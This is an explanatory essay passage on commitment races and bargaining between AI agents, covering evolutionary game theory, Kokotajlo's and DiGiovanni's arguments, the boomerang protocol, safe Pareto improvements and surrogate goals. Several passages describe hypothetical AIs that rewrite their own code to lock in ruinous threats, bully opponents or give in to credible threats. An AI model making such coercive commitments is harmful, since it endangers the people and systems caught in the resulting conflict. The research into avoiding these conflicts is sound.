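*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) tested this expectation with "dumb" players, who always use the same strategy, and several levels of "smart" players. Players at the first smart level know how many dumb players there are and what they do, and choose only strategies that could be a best response given this knowledge. Players at the second level also know what the first level does, and so on. Where several strategies remain, each player picks among them by an inherited preference, and the model imposes no penalty for being smart.

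Dumb players whose strategies don't survive this sort of reasoning die out. But dumb players born with a good strategy do as well as anyone, or in Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". If there is a highest level of smartness, the smart players never drive out the dumb ones completely. If smartness uses up resources, sufficiently high levels disappear. In an even more surprising example from *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), players who best-respond to the previous generation fail to drive out players who inherited a dominated strategy.

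Stahl's smart players know how common each type is but don't recognise individual opponents, so nobody gives way to an opponent on the grounds that it is dumb. Stahl also assumes that the players face the same game every time. He expects ordinary dumb players to do worse when the games vary, though he thinks they could catch up by inheriting a separate response to each game.

#### When others can recognise a fixed player

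A fixed player may have an advantage if opponents can see what kind of player it is. *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior* (Banerjee and Weibull, 1995) considers players with fixed strategies who meet players who optimise. In one version, the optimisers know exactly what their opponent will do, as the stronger agent does here. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) cites this work as an example of how limited rationality can be an advantage when others can observe it.

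Chicken shows how this could happen. Suppose a share *g* of drivers always go straight. The others recognise these fixed drivers and swerve, but randomise in the usual way when they meet each other. A fixed driver gets 1 against an adaptable driver and −10 against another fixed driver, for an average of 1 − 11*g*. An adaptable driver averages −0.1 − 0.9*g*. The two averages are equal when *g* is about 11%. Fixed drivers do better than adaptable ones and become more common until they reach this share, beyond which they crash into each other too often to keep their advantage.

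Both types persist, and both average about −0.2, which is worse than the −0.1 that drivers would get if all of them were adaptable.

Recognising opponents doesn't always have such dramatic results. In the earlier paper *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, Banerjee and Weibull (1993) studied players who respond to an observable characteristic of their opponent. Others had found examples where such responses led evolution away from Nash equilibrium. Banerjee and Weibull found that these examples weren't robust, and that the close connection between evolution and equilibrium survives in a slightly more complicated form.

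#### Stubborn players in a demand game

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) comes closest to the demand game. Two players divide a pie and may recognise each other's strategies. "Obstinate" players make the same demand of everyone, while "sophisticated" players adapt to what they expect their opponent to do. If the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. Ellingsen's 1995 working paper describes the successful strategy as accepting any share of at least half and rejecting anything smaller, which is essentially the rule that protected the agent in the previous section.

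Suppose pairs of players divide 10 units. A share *y* of players yield to any demand, and the rest insist on 5. Yielders split evenly with each other, so everyone gets 5. A newcomer who always demands 9 gets 9 from the yielders and nothing from the rest, for an average of 9*y*. Demanding 9 therefore does worse than insisting on 5 as long as fewer than 5/9 of players yield.

Sophisticated players do better when the size of the pie is uncertain enough. If only 8 units are available, two people who each insist on 5 get nothing, while someone who can adapt takes the remaining 3 when facing one of them. But Ellingsen points out that flexible players attract greedy ones, so some bargaining ends in conflict.

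#### Levels of reasoning

Mohlin's players differ in how many steps of reasoning they can follow. Type 0 acts at random. Type 1 thinks everyone else is type 0 and best-responds. Each higher type believes everyone else is a lower type, knows how common those types are, and best-responds to the mixture. Experiments suggest that most people facing an unfamiliar game behave like type 1 or 2. Mohlin asks why evolution hasn't made people more sophisticated.

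In one version, players can't see each other's types. In the other, a higher type recognises a lower one and best-responds to what it will do, but the lower type can't identify the higher one. Two players of the same type recognise each other and play a Nash equilibrium.

The traveler's dilemma shows how much this matters. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Each player wants to name one less than the other, so in equilibrium both name 2.

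If types are hidden, only players who can follow the reasoning to the end, or as far as anyone in the population can, survive in this game. If higher types can recognise lower ones, two equally sophisticated players still name 2 and get 2 each. But when a type 1 player meets a type 2 player, the type 1 player names 196, and the type 2 player foresees this and names 195. The type 1 player gets 193 and the type 2 player gets 197, both far more than the 2 that each would get if two type 2 players met.

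Mohlin calls this a commitment advantage of the lower types. It leads to a mixed population in which no type above 0 dies out, as long as the number of types isn't too large compared with the range of numbers. He leaves out the effort of thinking, and including it would help the lower types further.

For games with the same pattern of best responses as chicken, Mohlin finds that all types above 0 survive in equal numbers if higher types recognise lower ones. This can't be right for every payoff in such games, because equal shares are stable only if both drivers get the same payoff when one goes straight and the other swerves.

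With the payoffs used here, the most sophisticated type does not earn the most. Once type 0 has died out, type 1 always swerves when it meets a higher type. Type 2 thinks everyone else is type 1, so it goes straight. Type 3 recognises type 2, foresees this and swerves. In a population with equal numbers of the three, type 2 therefore earns the most, about 0.63 on average, compared with −0.03 for type 3 and −0.70 for type 1. Type 2 profits from its mistake because type 3 can predict it. Type 1 is even less sophisticated but doesn't benefit, because its mistake makes it cautious.

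#### Players who fake it

Being unable to adapt often helps a player if others can see it. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) shows that in almost every game, a player can gain from somewhat distorted preferences because of how opponents respond to them. But if a visible trait wins concessions, others may gain by pretending to have it.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models preferences and the ability to deceive as evolving together. Greater sophistication subtracts from a player's payoff, but with some probability it lets the player make a less sophisticated opponent believe anything about what the player will do. When no deception occurs, the players see each other's real preferences.

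In almost all games of this kind, a population can be stable only if every pair plays in the way that maximizes its total payoff. If players can also punish each other, such an outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the cost of becoming more sophisticated divided by the chance that the extra sophistication lets a player fool the least sophisticated opponents. For example, if the extra sophistication costs 1 and that chance is 50%, the effective cost is 2.

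Chicken and the demand game are exceptions because several outcomes tie for the highest total payoff. Rock-paper-scissors is another exception, and Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population for it with several levels of sophistication. The more sophisticated players beat the simpler ones, but their gains only just offset the burden of being more sophisticated.

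## When both sides hurry to commit

An opponent that writes 9 is relying on the agent to find out and yield. If each side can predict the other, both can try this, and each wants to settle on a demand before it learns the other's. Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*.

Kokotajlo thinks such races arise between "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care whether somebody deliberately created the bad options it faces. He calls consequentialists both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

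### What it means to be first

Who comes first in this race depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it chooses, not on the date. A consequentialist yields to whatever commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose a powerful agent works out in January that a human will write 9 in June, and writes down 1 the same day. It moved first by the calendar but second in the race, because its number depended on the human's.

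An agent can therefore gain an advantage by thinking less. The human who writes 9 stops thinking early, and by the time the agent has worked out that choice, it has to treat the 9 as fixed.

Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the pressure to commit early. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it before it learns anything that would weaken its position. But at that stage it also knows little that would help it choose well, which is Soto's trade-off again.

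Kokotajlo considers the objection that a clever agent would see the danger and make a better commitment. He replies that agents want to think before doing anything drastic, but the race pushes them to commit sooner than they otherwise would, when they may be less wise than we are now. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players alternate between turns, each choosing to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass. Both gain if they keep passing for a while, but each wants to take the money just before the other does.

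### When neither side looks

Refusing to simulate the other agent is itself a strategic choice in the race to commit. Suppose two agents who can simulate each other play the demand game with 10 units. Each can either simulate the other and choose the best response, or refuse to and demand 9. If both simulate, each waits for the other's demand, so assume they settle on an even split.

| | Other looks | Other refuses and writes 9 |
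|---|---|---|
| **Look** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Refuse and write 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of chicken. If the other agent refuses with probability *p*, refusing brings 9(1 − *p*) on average and looking brings 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, so refusing is better whenever *p* is below 80%. Two agents that each put the chance of the other refusing at 50% will therefore both refuse and get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each refuses 80% of the time, so they clash in 64% of their meetings and average 1.8 units each, compared with 5 if both looked.

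In the Copenhagen experiment, refusing to look helped because the first mover saw the refusal before he named his demand. Here, neither agent learns of the other's refusal in time. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes the same point about updateless agents. If two such agents keep their choices independent of each other's demands, they are back in an ordinary game of chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and they may start from different beliefs.

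### Two ideas of what is fair

Even agents that aren't greedy can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a little while about game theory, and each then alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

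The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains from an agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two solutions often coincide, but they differ if, for example, A and B are dividing 12 units and B has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each side 6, because 6 × 6 is the largest product available. A could gain at most 12 and B at most 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its maximum, which is 8 for A and 4 for B. If A insists on 8 and B insists on 6, their demands total 14 units, which is more than the 12 available.

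People seldom end up in fights like this, but Kokotajlo lists reasons why AIs might. A person can't easily commit for life to carrying out a ruinous threat, while an AI might do so by changing its code, and might more easily prove that it had. An AI may also be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which might have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to it.

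### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. An agent can learn of a demand without yielding to it. Under his rule, the agent yields only some of the time, so an opponent gains nothing by having committed earlier.

Kokotajlo agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle this well, but he is less confident about the AIs people will build. Under most standard accounts of rationality, an agent should pick the best response, and developers might design an AI to follow one of these accounts. An AI might also develop such habits early on because they work well in most situations. By the time it could change itself into something more sophisticated, it might already be in a race to commit.

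Training may matter here. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion, after reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results. An agent that follows causal decision theory and hasn't committed beforehand will write 1 when it learns of a 9. The experiment is a first demonstration on one model, and sympathy in discussion may not carry over to high-stakes bargaining, but the change is in the direction that worries Kokotajlo.

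He has also given reasons for optimism. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, and bullies gain less as more agents resist them. Agents that learned from people or went through something like natural selection may have inherited defences against exploitation. An AI could also avoid thinking in detail about hostile opponents until it has found a good way to bargain.

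Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He suggested that clever agents might simply try to win the race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky replied that he had only described properties a solution would need and couldn't derive one from first principles.

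#### Does the opponent's choice depend on yours?

DiGiovanni questions whether a fair policy protects an agent as well as Yudkowsky suggests. It works if nearly everyone adopts a compatible policy, or if opponents choose theirs in response to the agent's. But the agent refuses to let its own policy depend on its opponent's, so it can't be sure the opponent will be more accommodating. Even a flexible and sophisticated reasoner may commit to 9 without looking, and its policy will then be fixed by the time the two meet.

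Even if both agents follow the same decision theory, they might start from different beliefs, pay attention to different evidence or simplify the problem in different ways. One agent's decision to be fair is then only weak evidence of what the other will decide.

In a discussion of DiGiovanni's post, a critic argued that an agent should act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, since agents that do this end up with more. DiGiovanni answered that commitments help because other agents observe them and adjust. An agent that has never had a chance to show this opponent its policy doesn't get that benefit by acting as though it had, so it needs some other reason to expect a fair response. The critic suggested that evidence that most agents reject excessive demands could be such a reason. DiGiovanni agreed that this matters, but pointed out that an agent committed to a high demand can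 make the same argument, claiming that others should accommodate its demand because it won't back down.

Recent work on language models bears on whether such agents' choices depend on each other. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models cooperate as readily with a stranger whose behaviour is correlated with theirs as with a copy of themselves. Different model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, which supports DiGiovanni's doubt that capable agents will all reason alike. The researchers could account for about half the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios after watching it in only 5 to 10 others. An agent might therefore learn enough about an opponent to become exploitable itself, even without seeing the opponent's code.

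*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) warns that cooperating at a distance takes more than willingness. A model that expects others to reason as it does may be exploited by models that don't. Chan saw some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, was vulnerable to this.

DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he disputes the claim that they are certain to avoid it.

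### Taking one's time before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives a more confident answer, arguing that there is no need to rush. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has done so much computing that the other side can no longer follow its reasoning. Until then, it can keep thinking about what to demand, provided it doesn't simulate its opponent. It knows that the opponent is probably doing the same, so it has a reason to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the opponent's.

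The post adds a rule to limit the damage if the two sides' demands add up to slightly more than is available. Suppose each side wants 51% of a pie, so the demands exceed it by 2 points. Each side destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's losses lead it to punish the other more, so the shares shrink until they settle at 47% each, a combined loss of 6 points.

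If both sides demand *d* percent and the demands overlap, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent, or nothing if that is negative. For example, each gets 35% if both demand 55%, and 20% if both demand 60%.

The second punishment discourages agents from gambling that an opponent will give in. Without it, an agent facing an opponent that wants 51% could ask for 70% and still get 49%, the same as if it had asked for 49%. With the second punishment on both sides, asking for 70% leaves the agent with 28% and the opponent with 9%.

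Within days, the author noticed that an agent might accurately imagine its opponent by accident while still deciding what to demand. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found a worse problem. An agent seems to lose nothing by making an exception for opponents that committed before they could have known about it. Like the exception for makers who never thought about the agent, this rewards committing early and in ignorance. The author concluded that commitment races may remain a serious problem, and now claims only that the rule can keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

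### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal gives agents time to take a commitment back. Under the boomerang protocol, agents register their commitments on a shared system such as a blockchain or with an international body. In chicken, this would be like throwing out a steering wheel that comes back once, so that its owner can catch it. The main rules are these:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and nobody can shorten the delay.
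2. Before the delay ends, its maker submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in coded form so that nobody else can read it. The maker reveals it only after the delay ends. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A final decision may depend on another agent's final decision only if the other agent committed earlier.

The secrecy prevents a second race. If an agent could prove early on that it wouldn't withdraw, both would hurry to do so.

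Suppose Alice commits to going straight and Bob, who hasn't yet heard, does the same a second later. Each gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, −20 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −100 for a crash. Bob committed second, so he can submit "I withdraw if Alice doesn't." If Alice keeps her commitment, he swerves and gets −20 instead of −100. If she withdraws, he goes straight and gets 10, just as he would if he had kept his commitment unconditionally. Bob therefore does at least as well with the conditional decision as with an unconditional one, and Alice, who can work this out, keeps her commitment.

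A fourth rule lets them improve on this. Bob can let Alice's decision depend on a new commitment from him, even though it comes later. He might offer to stop, announce that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. If she stops too, she gets 11 instead of 10 and he gets −1 instead of −20.

But Bob's reasoning assumes that Alice can't foresee his coded decision. If she can run his program, she may be able to learn the decision without breaking the code. He could then do better by going straight unconditionally, because she would foresee a crash and withdraw. A reputation for ruthlessness could have the same effect, as could a trusted go-between who encodes Bob's publicly announced decision and keeps the key secret. So the protocol is weakest when agents can predict each other well.

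It also works only if nearly everyone uses the same system and gives up making commitments elsewhere, which its designer considers the hardest part. Even then, it still leaves one race at the start, which Alice wins by a second.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Agents that can read each other's commitments might not need a central system. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the 60% before they find out. To avoid this, each could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI might expect others to demand more if they know it will back down, and so stick with an unconditional demand.

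DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can go wrong even when programs read each other's code without delay. Two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Slot both choose | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
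| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

A stubborn program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same unless it detects that the other program is stubborn, in which case it accepts the other slot. Let *f* be the probability that the other side sends a flexible program. A stubborn program earns 3*f* on average. A flexible one earns 1 against a stubborn opponent and nothing against another flexible one, because each chooses its own owner's slot, so it averages 1 − *f*. Being stubborn is therefore better whenever *f* is above one quarter. If both people think there is an even chance that the other will send a flexible program, both send stubborn ones and they don't meet.

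Conditional commitments work much better in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program can cooperate if and only if the other program has the same code. Both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need assurance that the other will cooperate. In chicken and the demand game, the sides disagree about which good outcome to aim for, so each has a reason to make the other's program adapt.

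### Making a clash less costly

The remaining approach leaves open who should yield. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) considered people who send representatives to play a game for them. They asked whether these people can change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as before, without having to estimate how the representatives will play. They called such a change a safe Pareto improvement. An ordinary Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

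For example, two countries that might fight over a territory could agree to hold a lottery in place of a war, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. They would still reach any deal they would have reached without the lottery, and if they would have fought, one of them would still get the territory, but without a war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a safe Pareto improvement for a version of chicken. The second driver has a third option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Without an agreement, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better for them. But the drivers can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal what they wrote, and then act and pay each other according to a fixed scheme. For instance,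 if the first wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3 units.

| What they choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve and otherwise has both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so in both games a driver does better to dare if the chance that the other dares is below one sixth. Each can therefore expect the other to behave as in the original game, and both should accept the scheme even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

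This argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. The scheme also requires binding agreements and a way to make payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that safe improvements exist in more games when players can also destroy some of their own payoff. If players can sign contracts with outsiders, with terms that depend on the game's result, safe improvements exist in almost any game whose total payoff varies.

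Another method, a surrogate goal, reduces the harm from threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something new, such as preventing anyone from making a certain harmless object, and to give in to threats against this goal as often as it would have to threats against its real goals. A threatener then does just as well by threatening to make the object, and carrying out that threat harms nothing the original agent cared about.

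#### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each player's program try to renegotiate. The program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays as it would have anyway.
2. If so, it works out what the two original strategies would lead to, and keeps that outcome if no other would be better for both.
3. Otherwise, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the clash. The set may depend on what the other program is willing to accept.
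4. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, the clash goes ahead.

In the meeting example, two assistants that insist on different slots could fall back on Slot 3, and both people would get 1 instead of nothing. With sets, the programs don't have to specify exactly the same compromise in advance.

Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that neither player has a reason to refuse to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets no less than its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. A player can safely offer this much because its opponent does no better than it would have by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward greed.

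The guarantee is worth more in some games than in others. In the chicken game used throughout, a driver's lowest efficient payoff is −1, far better than the −10 from a crash. In the demand game, a 10–0 split is efficient, so the guarantee is 0, which two agents that both write 9 already get without it.

#### What might stop agents from agreeing

Making a clash less harmful can also make it more likely. Suppose both drivers know that a clash will give each of them −1 instead of −10. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight also gets −1, so neither has anything to lose by going straight. If both always go straight, each gets −1, whereas two drivers who randomised in the original game averaged −0.1. Making clashes less harmful is safe only if the drivers go straight no more often than they would have otherwise.

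An agent that expects its opponent to back down may therefore refuse to take part. DiGiovanni's 2023 post describes an AI that reasons that if it agrees to soften a possible conflict, the other side will have less to fear and will demand more. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in circumstances that never arose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this promise. Under the first, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Under the second, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. The drivers above would keep the first promise but break the second if they went straight against everyone because they expected everyone to take part. Researchers haven't settled whether the second promise is necessary.

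Opponents that stay out might also bargain harder against agents known to take part, and agents that take part might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result deals with all three dangers, but only if players choose their programs independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to alternatives, and don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The agenda treats all these assumptions as open to question. It also reports a flaw in the 2024 algorithm, which offers the fallback outcome too freely and so invites harder bargaining. The researchers think making the offer conditional could fix this.

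The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without being told to. It worries more that early systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments that rule out such improvements. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. In April 2026, the Center found that current models mostly reasoned poorly about these ideas. It planned to test when models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

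Surrogate goals may work as a remedy only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, because an agent that sets its demands after adopting them still has something to lose if its opponent carries out a threat.
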